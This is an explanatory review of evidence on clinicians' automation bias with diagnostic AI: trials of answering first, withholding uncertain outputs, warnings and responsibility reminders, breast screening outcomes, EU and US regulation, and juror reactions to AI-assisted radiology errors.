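The easiest form of forcing to introduce in a clinic is to ask for the clinician's own answer before showing the AI's. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 findings. Those who answered first rarely revised their answers. They agreed with the AI less often whether or not it was right, so they were more independent of it but no better at judging it.

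Answering first took no extra time overall. But the radiologists who did so found the AI less useful, and they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. This is worrying, because a disagreement is a good reason to ask someone else.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, compared two reading orders in 70 doctors who diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82%. Without AI, doctors scored 75%. The 3-point difference between the orders could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, however, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first.

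This is unsurprising, since the AI scored nearly 90% by itself. Everett and colleagues did not separate right advice from wrong, so the trial can't show which order better protects doctors from the AI's mistakes. Among doctors who answered first, the score for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12.

The trial also revealed a problem with consulting a language model second. Doctors in this group pasted their own three diagnoses into the chat along with the case, and the model's supposedly independent list then contained all three in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% in the other group. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes the same influence, which can reinforce a doctor's mistake as easily as a correct answer. Software could avoid this by running the model on the case alone and hiding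 the result until the doctor has answered. X-ray models don't have this problem because they receive only the image.

The most direct test of wrong advice gave the least encouraging result. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal. The AI classified 90% of the first ten recordings correctly, then 60%, 50% and 0% of the next three sets of ten. In the last set, participants who gave an answer before seeing the AI's had 52% of their final answers correct, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

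That difference could be due to chance, but it is the opposite of what the researchers predicted. Among participants who answered before seeing the AI, first answers did not get worse over the experiment, but final answers did, because participants gave up correct answers they had just reached. Schlicker and colleagues had told everyone that the AI was 96% accurate, and they suggest that this led participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI. Only six of the 48 reported noticing the AI's decline without a prompt.

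The last block was unrealistic because the AI was wrong every time, which few real systems are, and because the researchers had also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording. But the result shows that forming an opinion first is not enough if the clinician then trusts the AI more than her own judgment. Reading order also made no clear difference to accuracy in Xu and colleagues' skin trial.

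### Keeping the two opinions separate

Berger and colleagues propose that a clinician and the AI assess each case separately, so that the clinician never has to judge the AI's advice. If the two agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second clinician, who also works without the AI's output, breaks the tie.

Suppose each clinician is right with probability $p$ and everyone's errors are independent. When the AI is right, the final answer is wrong only if both clinicians are wrong. When the AI is wrong, the final answer is right only if both clinicians are right. The chances of a correct answer are therefore

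$$\text{AI right: } 1-(1-p)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{AI wrong: } p^2$$

Compared with one clinician alone, this gains $p(1-p)$ when the AI is right and loses the same amount when the AI is wrong, so it helps only if the AI is right more than half the time.

Berger and colleagues simulated the arrangement by recombining recorded answers from their ten datasets, and the results were close to this symmetry. When the AI was right, the arrangement was 15.9 points more accurate than people working alone and 10.4 points more accurate than people who saw the AI's advice in the usual way. When the AI was wrong, it was less accurate than these groups by 17.2 and 11.9 points respectively. Overall, it was about 4.5 points more accurate than showing people the advice, because the AI was right 77% of the time.

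The arrangement makes better use of correct advice but gives less protection against wrong advice, which matters for a tail class. In the worked example earlier, clinicians found 80% of cases alone but only 67% with a model whose sensitivity was 40%. Under the tie-break rule, they would find about 77%, which is better than if they were shown the output but worse than if the model were not used for that condition.

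The rule also needs a second clinician for 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Many breast screening programmes already use two readers, but replacing one of them with a weaker AI can reduce accuracy. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, final decisions were right 80.8% of the time when an AI read first and 85.0% when a radiologist read first.

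### Withholding doubtful outputs

Selective prediction hides AI outputs that are likely to be wrong and tells the clinician that it has hidden them. When developers evaluate it, they usually assume that clinicians then decide as they would without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, with 259 clinicians who treat acute respiratory failure. Several of these researchers had earlier run the heatmap trial, which involved the same condition.

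Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. The AI gave separate scores for pneumonia, heart failure and COPD. For three of the six patients, the researchers had selected at least one score to withhold. One randomly chosen group of clinicians saw every score, while the other saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the selected scores.

| Decisions selected for withholding | Correct treatment | Treated without having the condition | Had the condition but went untreated |
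|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Predictions shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Predictions withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions removed the extra unnecessary treatment but not the extra missed treatment, which stayed as high as when clinicians saw the wrong predictions. Overall accuracy may have recovered more than the 55% figure suggests, since error rates of 41% and 42% imply an accuracy of 58% or 59%. The researchers estimated each column with a separate statistical model, so the columns need not agree exactly.

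Withholding a score wasn't neutral, perhaps because clinicians took a missing score to mean that the AI had found nothing, even though they had to tick a box confirming that it didn't mean this. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the conditions with visible scores came to mind more easily. If the screen shows that heart failure is likely and gives no score for pneumonia, heart failure already seems to explain the patient's breathlessness, and the clinician may not look for a second cause.

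Experience with decision-support software might help. Among clinicians who had used it before, the rate of missed treatment was 2 percentage points higher with AI than without, compared with 13 points higher among the rest. But the experienced group also contained more physicians and older clinicians, and the study was too small to compare the groups reliably.

In one respect, the trial tested selective prediction under easier conditions than a hospital would face. The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, along with enough correct ones to make up about 11% of those withheld. A hospital wouldn't have the diagnoses yet, so it would have to rely on something like the model's confidence, which separated right from wrong positive results only modestly in Chapagai and colleagues' X-ray tests. The software would then show many wrong outputs and hide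 many right ones.

An experiment on diagnosing torn knee ligaments shows what a realistic rule might achieve. Forty clinicians read 200 MRI scans with and without AI, and their accuracy rose from 87.2% without it to 96.4% with it. When the AI was right and they had been wrong alone, they gave the right answer with AI about 97% of the time. When the AI was wrong and they had been right alone, they switched to a wrong answer about 24% of the time.

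The researchers then modelled which outputs were more likely to mislead a clinician than to correct one. These were the scores between about 0.10 and 0.88, where the AI was least certain. Hiding them would have affected 16 of the 200 scans. Across all 8,000 readings, misled answers would have fallen from 132 to 77, and corrected answers only from 833 to 806.

In theory this is an excellent tradeoff, but the researchers derived and tested the rule on the same readings, and they assumed that clinicians would treat a hidden output as if there were no AI. That assumption may be more accurate when the AI assesses a single condition, because there are no other scores to draw clinicians' attention. Jabbour and colleagues cite a wildlife conservation task of this kind in which withholding predictions did reduce the harm from wrong ones.

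Hiding uncertain outputs also can't catch confident misses. A score of 0.08, like the one for pneumomediastinum in the opening example, would fall outside the uncertain range and still be shown as a negative.

### Warnings and confidence signals

A warning is easy to add, but a mild one may have no effect. In each of three experiments, 40 untrained volunteers searched mammograms on which software had drawn boxes around suspected cancers. Half read that the boxes were helpful, and half read a warning. In the first experiment, warning people that the boxes could cause them to miss a cancer if used incorrectly made no difference.

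In the second experiment, the warning said that the boxes were often wrong and told volunteers to ignore them. They raised fewer false alarms and missed fewer cancers when the box was in the wrong place. They still benefited from correct boxes, probably because a red box draws the eye even when people try to ignore it. But they missed just as many of the cancers that had no box.

The third experiment repeated the strong warning with cancer in only 10% of the images instead of half. The warning reduced false alarms but not missed cancers. Its effect is hard to isolate because the comparison group had read instructions to use the boxes. A hospital also could not realistically buy software and then tell its radiologists to ignore it.

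More specific signals might work better than a general warning. Qazi and colleagues designed their second trial, with 72 AI-trained physicians, around two nudges: accuracy anchoring, which sets expectations about how often the AI is right, and colour-coded signals of its confidence. Other experiments suggest caution about both. An accuracy figure can reassure people too much, as the 96% figure may have done with the heart recordings.

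In the knee experiment, every output came with a colour-coded confidence level, and the researchers had warned clinicians not to rely on low-confidence outputs. Clinicians were still misled most often where the AI's confidence was 25%. In interviews afterwards, they denied that the AI had misled them. The signals may still have prevented some errors, but the experiment had no comparison without the colours. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, telling people the AI's confidence when it was unsure did not clearly improve on giving the explanation alone.

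Confidence signals are also only as reliable as the model's calibration. For a tail class, developers may have too few cases to check whether predictions made with 90% confidence are correct about 90% of the time.

### Reminders of responsibility

*Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) tested whether physicians judge AI advice better when they know who is responsible for mistakes. Ninety-six physicians diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could then change their answers. One group read that they bore full responsibility, and another that they shared it equally with the AI's developers. A third, "dynamic" group saw reminders about responsibility when they disagreed with the AI. The control group was given no responsibility arrangement.

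The dynamic group's final accuracy was 71.7%, 12.5 points higher than the control group's 59.2% (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). The group with full responsibility scored 59.6%, about the same as the control group, so liability alone may not make doctors more careful. The group with equal responsibility scored 49.6%, which is lower than the control group, but the difference could be due to chance.

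Liu and Wu did not report results separately for correct and incorrect AI advice. The dynamic group agreed with the AI and changed its answers more often than the control group, so its improvement might come from following good advice more readily. But the equal-responsibility group also changed its answers more often, and it had the lowest accuracy. Either the reminders helped physicians choose which answers to change, or groups of 24 are too small to give stable results.

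The reminders would also never appear for a rare disease that both the physician and the AI had missed, because the experiment moved straight to the next case when the two agreed.

### How the safeguards compare

Hiding uncertain AI outputs on knee MRI and strongly warning readers about the boxes on mammograms both reduced errors when the advice was wrong, while losing little of the benefit when it was right. The knee MRI result comes from a simulation, and the mammogram result comes from untrained volunteers who viewed images, half of which showed cancer. None of these safeguards has yet been shown to do the same for clinicians looking for a rare condition. For comparison, the last row covers the image marks tested in earlier trials.

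| Safeguard | Effect under wrong advice | Effect under right advice | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive forcing, Buçinca and colleagues | Accuracy 27% instead of 8% | Accuracy about 5 points lower, by inference | More complex to use, and slower in one version |
| Answering first, Fogliato and colleagues | Less agreement with the AI | Less agreement with the AI | Less interest in a colleague's opinion |
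| Answering first, Schlicker and colleagues | Accuracy 52% instead of 65%, possibly chance | Not reported separately | None reported |
| Answering first, Everett and colleagues | Not reported separately | Not reported separately | The AI's list echoes the doctor's |
| Separate opinions with a tie-break, Berger and colleagues | Accuracy 11.9 points lower than with advice shown | Accuracy 10.4 points higher | A second person for 22% to 49% of cases |
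| Withholding wrong outputs, Jabbour and colleagues | Accuracy 55% instead of 50% | Not part of the main results | Missed treatment stays high |
| Hiding uncertain outputs, knee MRI simulation | 42% fewer misled answers | 3% fewer corrected answers | Confident errors stay visible |
| Strong warning, mammogram experiments | Fewer misses with misplaced boxes, but not when cancer was rare | No clear loss | No help with unmarked cancers |
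| Reminders at disagreement, Liu and Wu | Not reported separately | Not reported separately | No reminder when both are wrong in the same way |
| Marks on the image | No clear change | More use of correct advice | Faster acceptance of all advice |

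## Evidence from hospitals, and what law and liability demand

Most of the experiments described so far used selected cases and an AI that was wrong far more often than good software would be. Studies of real patients avoid both problems. The largest, in breast screening, show that AI can improve results overall, but they provide much less evidence about whether clinicians follow its mistakes.

### Breast screening

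Researchers in the Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening supported by software. The software sorted the mammograms by risk, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes. One radiologist read those with a low or intermediate risk, and two read those with a high risk. The software also gave the radiologists advice as they read.

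*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results, published in January. The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, those diagnosed between two screening rounds or within two years of the last round. The detection rates in the table come from an earlier analysis that Sánchez summarises.

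| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). A rise of more than 18% is therefore unlikely, which met the trial's target, but the result doesn't establish a fall. Radiologists had 44% less reading to do. According to Diagnostic Imaging (2026), the researchers acknowledge that all the mammography equipment came from one manufacturer.

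The improvement in sensitivity is harder to interpret. The figures match the number of screen-detected cancers divided by the total of screen-detected and interval cancers, so finding more slow-growing cancers raises sensitivity even if it prevents no interval cancers. If the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity with AI would still have been about 78%. Some of the extra cancers might never have harmed the women who had them. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

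Other screening programmes have had broadly similar results. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists in a Korean study, working without a second reader, found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without it.

### How an overall benefit can hide automation bias

In an invented example, software flags 900 of 1,000 women with breast cancer. Without the software, radiologists find 684 of those 900 cancers and 55 of the other 100. With it, they find 774 of the flagged cancers but only 30 of the rest. Overall sensitivity rises from 73.9% to 80.4%, almost exactly as in MASAI, even though the radiologists miss 25 of the 55 unflagged cancers they would have found without the software. Automation bias in MASAI may have been much smaller or absent, and the trial's totals would fit that too. Even if radiologists in the trial did miss more of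 the unflagged cancers, automation bias might not be the cause, because a low risk score also meant that only one radiologist looked.

Hospitals can count cases of automation bias directly only if they know what the clinician's own answer was before she saw the AI's output. Routine records seldom contain that answer, because clinicians usually see the output before they commit to one. Hospitals can count how often clinicians overrule the software, but Sánchez warns that a rate near zero may mean either that clinicians accept the output uncritically or that the model is accurate.

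Researchers could use a randomised trial to work around the missing answers. They could run the software on the control group's mammograms afterwards, identify the cancers in both groups that it scored as low-risk, and compare how many of them the radiologists found in each group. The two sets of cancers should be similar because chance decided which women had AI-supported screening.

Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, kept the radiologists' opinions independent by hiding the AI's results from them. Mammograms that the AI scored above a set level went to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged them, so the AI could influence radiologists only at the discussion. One radiologist and the AI together found about as many cancers as two radiologists (ratio 1.04, 95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09).

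None of these screening results covers rare conditions separately. Gommers and colleagues break sensitivity down by age, breast density and whether the cancer was invasive. By the published rates, MASAI included about 780 cancers, so a type that makes up 1% of breast cancers would account for about eight of them, or four in each group. A new English trial will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). At similar rates, it would include about 50 such cases.

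Hospitals can also overlook a model's failures on a common condition. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez describes a later test on 38,455 hospital stays, in which the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians had seen the alerts one patient at a time, which made these failures hard to notice.

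Results with AI also can't show how clinicians perform once it is switched off. In a randomised trial of colonoscopy, doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 54.8% of patients with AI and 40.4% without it. But after four Polish centres introduced such software, the detection rate in colonoscopies done without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. That study compared three months before the software arrived with three months after, so a change in the mix of patients could also explain the fall.

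### A certified system that did not improve accuracy

The ALLIANCE trial tested Prof. Valmed, a system based on a language model. The system has had European approval for medical use since March 2025 and is on sale to clinicians. RheumNow's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that 82 physicians in Germany and Norway each diagnosed three written cases, so the trial did not test the system's use in care. The cases covered three uncommon diseases: Cogan syndrome (which inflames the eyes and inner ears), dermatomyositis (which affects the skin and muscles), and familial Mediterranean fever (which is inherited).

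Physicians first answered alone. Half then used Prof. Valmed, while the others could use anything except a language model, according to a copy of the trial's registration on Syfrah. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) gives the physicians' accuracy before assistance.

| | Prof. Valmed | Other resources |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct, before assistance | 22.2% | 23.3% |
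| First diagnosis correct, after assistance | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Correct diagnosis among up to three, after assistance | 49.2% | 39.2% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

The 10-point difference in the third row could be due to chance. The clear benefit was speed. If the researchers had compared the physicians' AI-assisted answers only with their unaided ones, the AI would have appeared to add 11 points of accuracy, but looking things up in the usual way helped just as much.

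Prof. Valmed alone put the right diagnosis first in 33.3% of cases and listed it among three in 47.6%, nearly the same as the physicians who used it. An exploratory analysis also found substantial overreliance on the system and little underreliance, though the similar scores alone don't prove that physicians copied it. Relying on a system that was right a third of the time could still help physicians who were right less than a quarter of the time alone. The average confidence of physicians who used it rose from 39% to 57%, exceeding their accuracy by a wider margin than before. Physicians in the other group were overconfident too.

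An earlier randomised trial with 50 physicians, which Sánchez describes, also found no clear improvement, but in that trial the AI was much better than its users. Physicians scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. From the lack of improvement alone, a hospital could not tell whether its doctors were relying on the AI too much or too little.

### What European law requires

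The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for high-risk AI systems. A political agreement in May 2026 kept AI-enabled medical devices under these requirements, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. The industry association MedTech Europe (2026) had wanted manufacturers to meet the requirements through medical device law alone. In July, the EU postponed the requirements for most of these devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. The requirements for the uses listed separately in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027.

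The rules could still change before then. The European Commission has also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where the high-risk requirements would not apply to them directly, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke.

Article 10, as adopted in 2024, requires training data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. This addresses some causes of missed diagnoses, such as wrong labels and the absence of some patient groups. But a training set can represent patients perfectly and still contain few cases of a rare condition, and adding more would make it less representative. Article 10 also requires data to have appropriate statistical properties and developers to identify gaps, so regulators could use those requirements to demand more cases of rare conditions.

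Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. It names automation bias and requires developers to enable overseers to remain aware of it, interpret the system's output correctly and overrule that output when necessary. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's focus on developers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A hospital, for example, decides how many scans a radiologist must read in an hour.

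The experiments give little reason to expect that awareness alone will help much. The students in Skitka's study knew that their aid could fail, and the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' study had taken a course on AI, but wrong advice still misled both groups. Article 14 could have more effect if regulators read "effectively" as requiring tests of whether clinicians catch errors when using the finished product.

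Article 13 requires systems to be transparent enough for hospitals to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for specific groups of people. They must also describe any relevant features that help explain the output. A manufacturer might therefore comply without displaying a heatmap. That seems sensible, because heatmaps have done little to help clinicians reject wrong advice. The performance figures could be more useful for rare conditions, but the article mentions groups of people, not separate diagnoses. A manufacturer could report that its software works equally well for men and women without revealing that it misses most cases of pneumomediastinum.

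Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. It covers only systems listed in Annex III, which include software that prioritises emergency patients but leave out most diagnostic devices. Because the explanation comes after the decision, it may help a patient challenge a diagnosis, but it can't help the clinician avoid the error.

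### What US law requires

A 2016 US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) still regulates the X-ray models described earlier. The exemption matters more for systems that suggest diagnoses from written records.

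In its 2022 guidance on the exemption, the FDA warned about automation bias, especially when clinicians have to act quickly or the software gives a single answer. A revision in January 2026 was more lenient towards software that gives a single recommendation.

The exemption depends on whether clinicians can review the reasons for a recommendation, but the trials show that people often accept advice without checking it. An explanation written as a fluent paragraph may also persuade clinicians without giving them anything to check. If the software fails to suggest a rare disease, clinicians have no recommendation for that disease to review.

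### What juries might decide

Courts decide whether a doctor was negligent by comparing her conduct with accepted practice. Few precedents show how AI changes that standard, so researchers have tested how jurors might react. Baird, Bernstein and colleagues asked 652 people whether a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed had met the duty of care, and asked another 682 the same question about one who had missed lung cancer. Each person read one of five versions of the case. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the results.

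| Jurors who sided with the patient | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors learned that 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, and jurors learned that 50% of its positive results are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI had flagged the brain bleed, jurors were 16.6 percentage points more likely to side with the patient than when there was no AI (p = 0.01). They treated the radiologist about the same as when there was no AI if the AI had missed the bleed too. Telling jurors the AI's error rates made them considerably more lenient toward the radiologist in the brain bleed case, but the smaller differences in the lung cancer case could be due to chance.

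These were individual reactions to a short written case. Real jurors would hear expert witnesses from both sides and discuss the verdict, which might weaken or strengthen the effect.

The results suggest that radiologists have an incentive to defer to the software when it flags an abnormality. Suppose a radiologist thinks a scan is normal but the software has flagged a bleed. If she overrules it and is wrong, jurors are more likely to blame her than if her hospital had no AI. If she follows a false flag, the patient may have an unnecessary scan, which seems less likely to end in a lawsuit, although the experiment didn't test this. Two of Kim and colleagues' radiologists said they would feel this pressure. In Bettelheim (2026), *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, Bernstein raises the same concern about unnecessary scans and tests. Sánchez classes the idea that AI increases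 such testing as plausible but untested.

When the software flags nothing, fear of a lawsuit pushes a radiologist less directly towards omission errors, because she takes no obvious legal risk by reporting a finding that it missed. But jurors were no harsher when she and the AI had both missed the bleed, so she has no extra legal reason to search more carefully after a negative result. Time spent on false flags may also leave her less time to search.

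Telling jurors how often negative results are wrong could mislead them about rare conditions. At a prevalence of 0.1%, only 0.1% of negative results would be wrong even if the software never flagged anything. That is a tenth of the rate that made jurors more lenient. If a radiologist and such software both missed a rare condition, she could cite this low error rate in her defence, even though the software can't detect the condition at all. Telling jurors the software's sensitivity for that condition would be fairer.

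The error rate is more informative for positive results. In the earlier X-ray example, more than 98% of the flags for a condition this rare were wrong. A juror who knew that would have good reason to forgive a radiologist for overruling a flag.

### Changing the incentive

Bettelheim's November 2026 article also covers a follow-up to the jury experiment, published in March. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims* reports that the follow-up had 282 participants and found that the way radiologists work with AI affects how jurors judge them. Double-checking the AI's results could reduce the blame on radiologists, but it takes time. It may reduce errors less than it reduces blame, since in the heart recording experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, people who had reached a correct answer alone often gave it up after seeing the AI's.

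The body that handles negligence claims against England's National Health Service has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor, according to an article by Daniel Sokol that Sánchez cites. Sokol advises doctors to record why they accepted or rejected the AI's advice. If doctors also recorded their own answer before they saw the advice, hospitals would have the information they now lack to measure automation bias.

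The American Medical Association wants new laws to protect clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. It also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. The effect on automation bias would depend on which decisions the laws protect. If they covered doctors who followed wrong advice but not those who wrongly overruled correct advice, deferring to the AI would carry even less legal risk for the doctor. Protecting any reasonable decision, whether to follow or overrule the AI, would avoid that. Such protection might not make doctors less careful, since physicians in Liu and Wu's experiment who were told they bore full responsibility were no more accurate than the control group.
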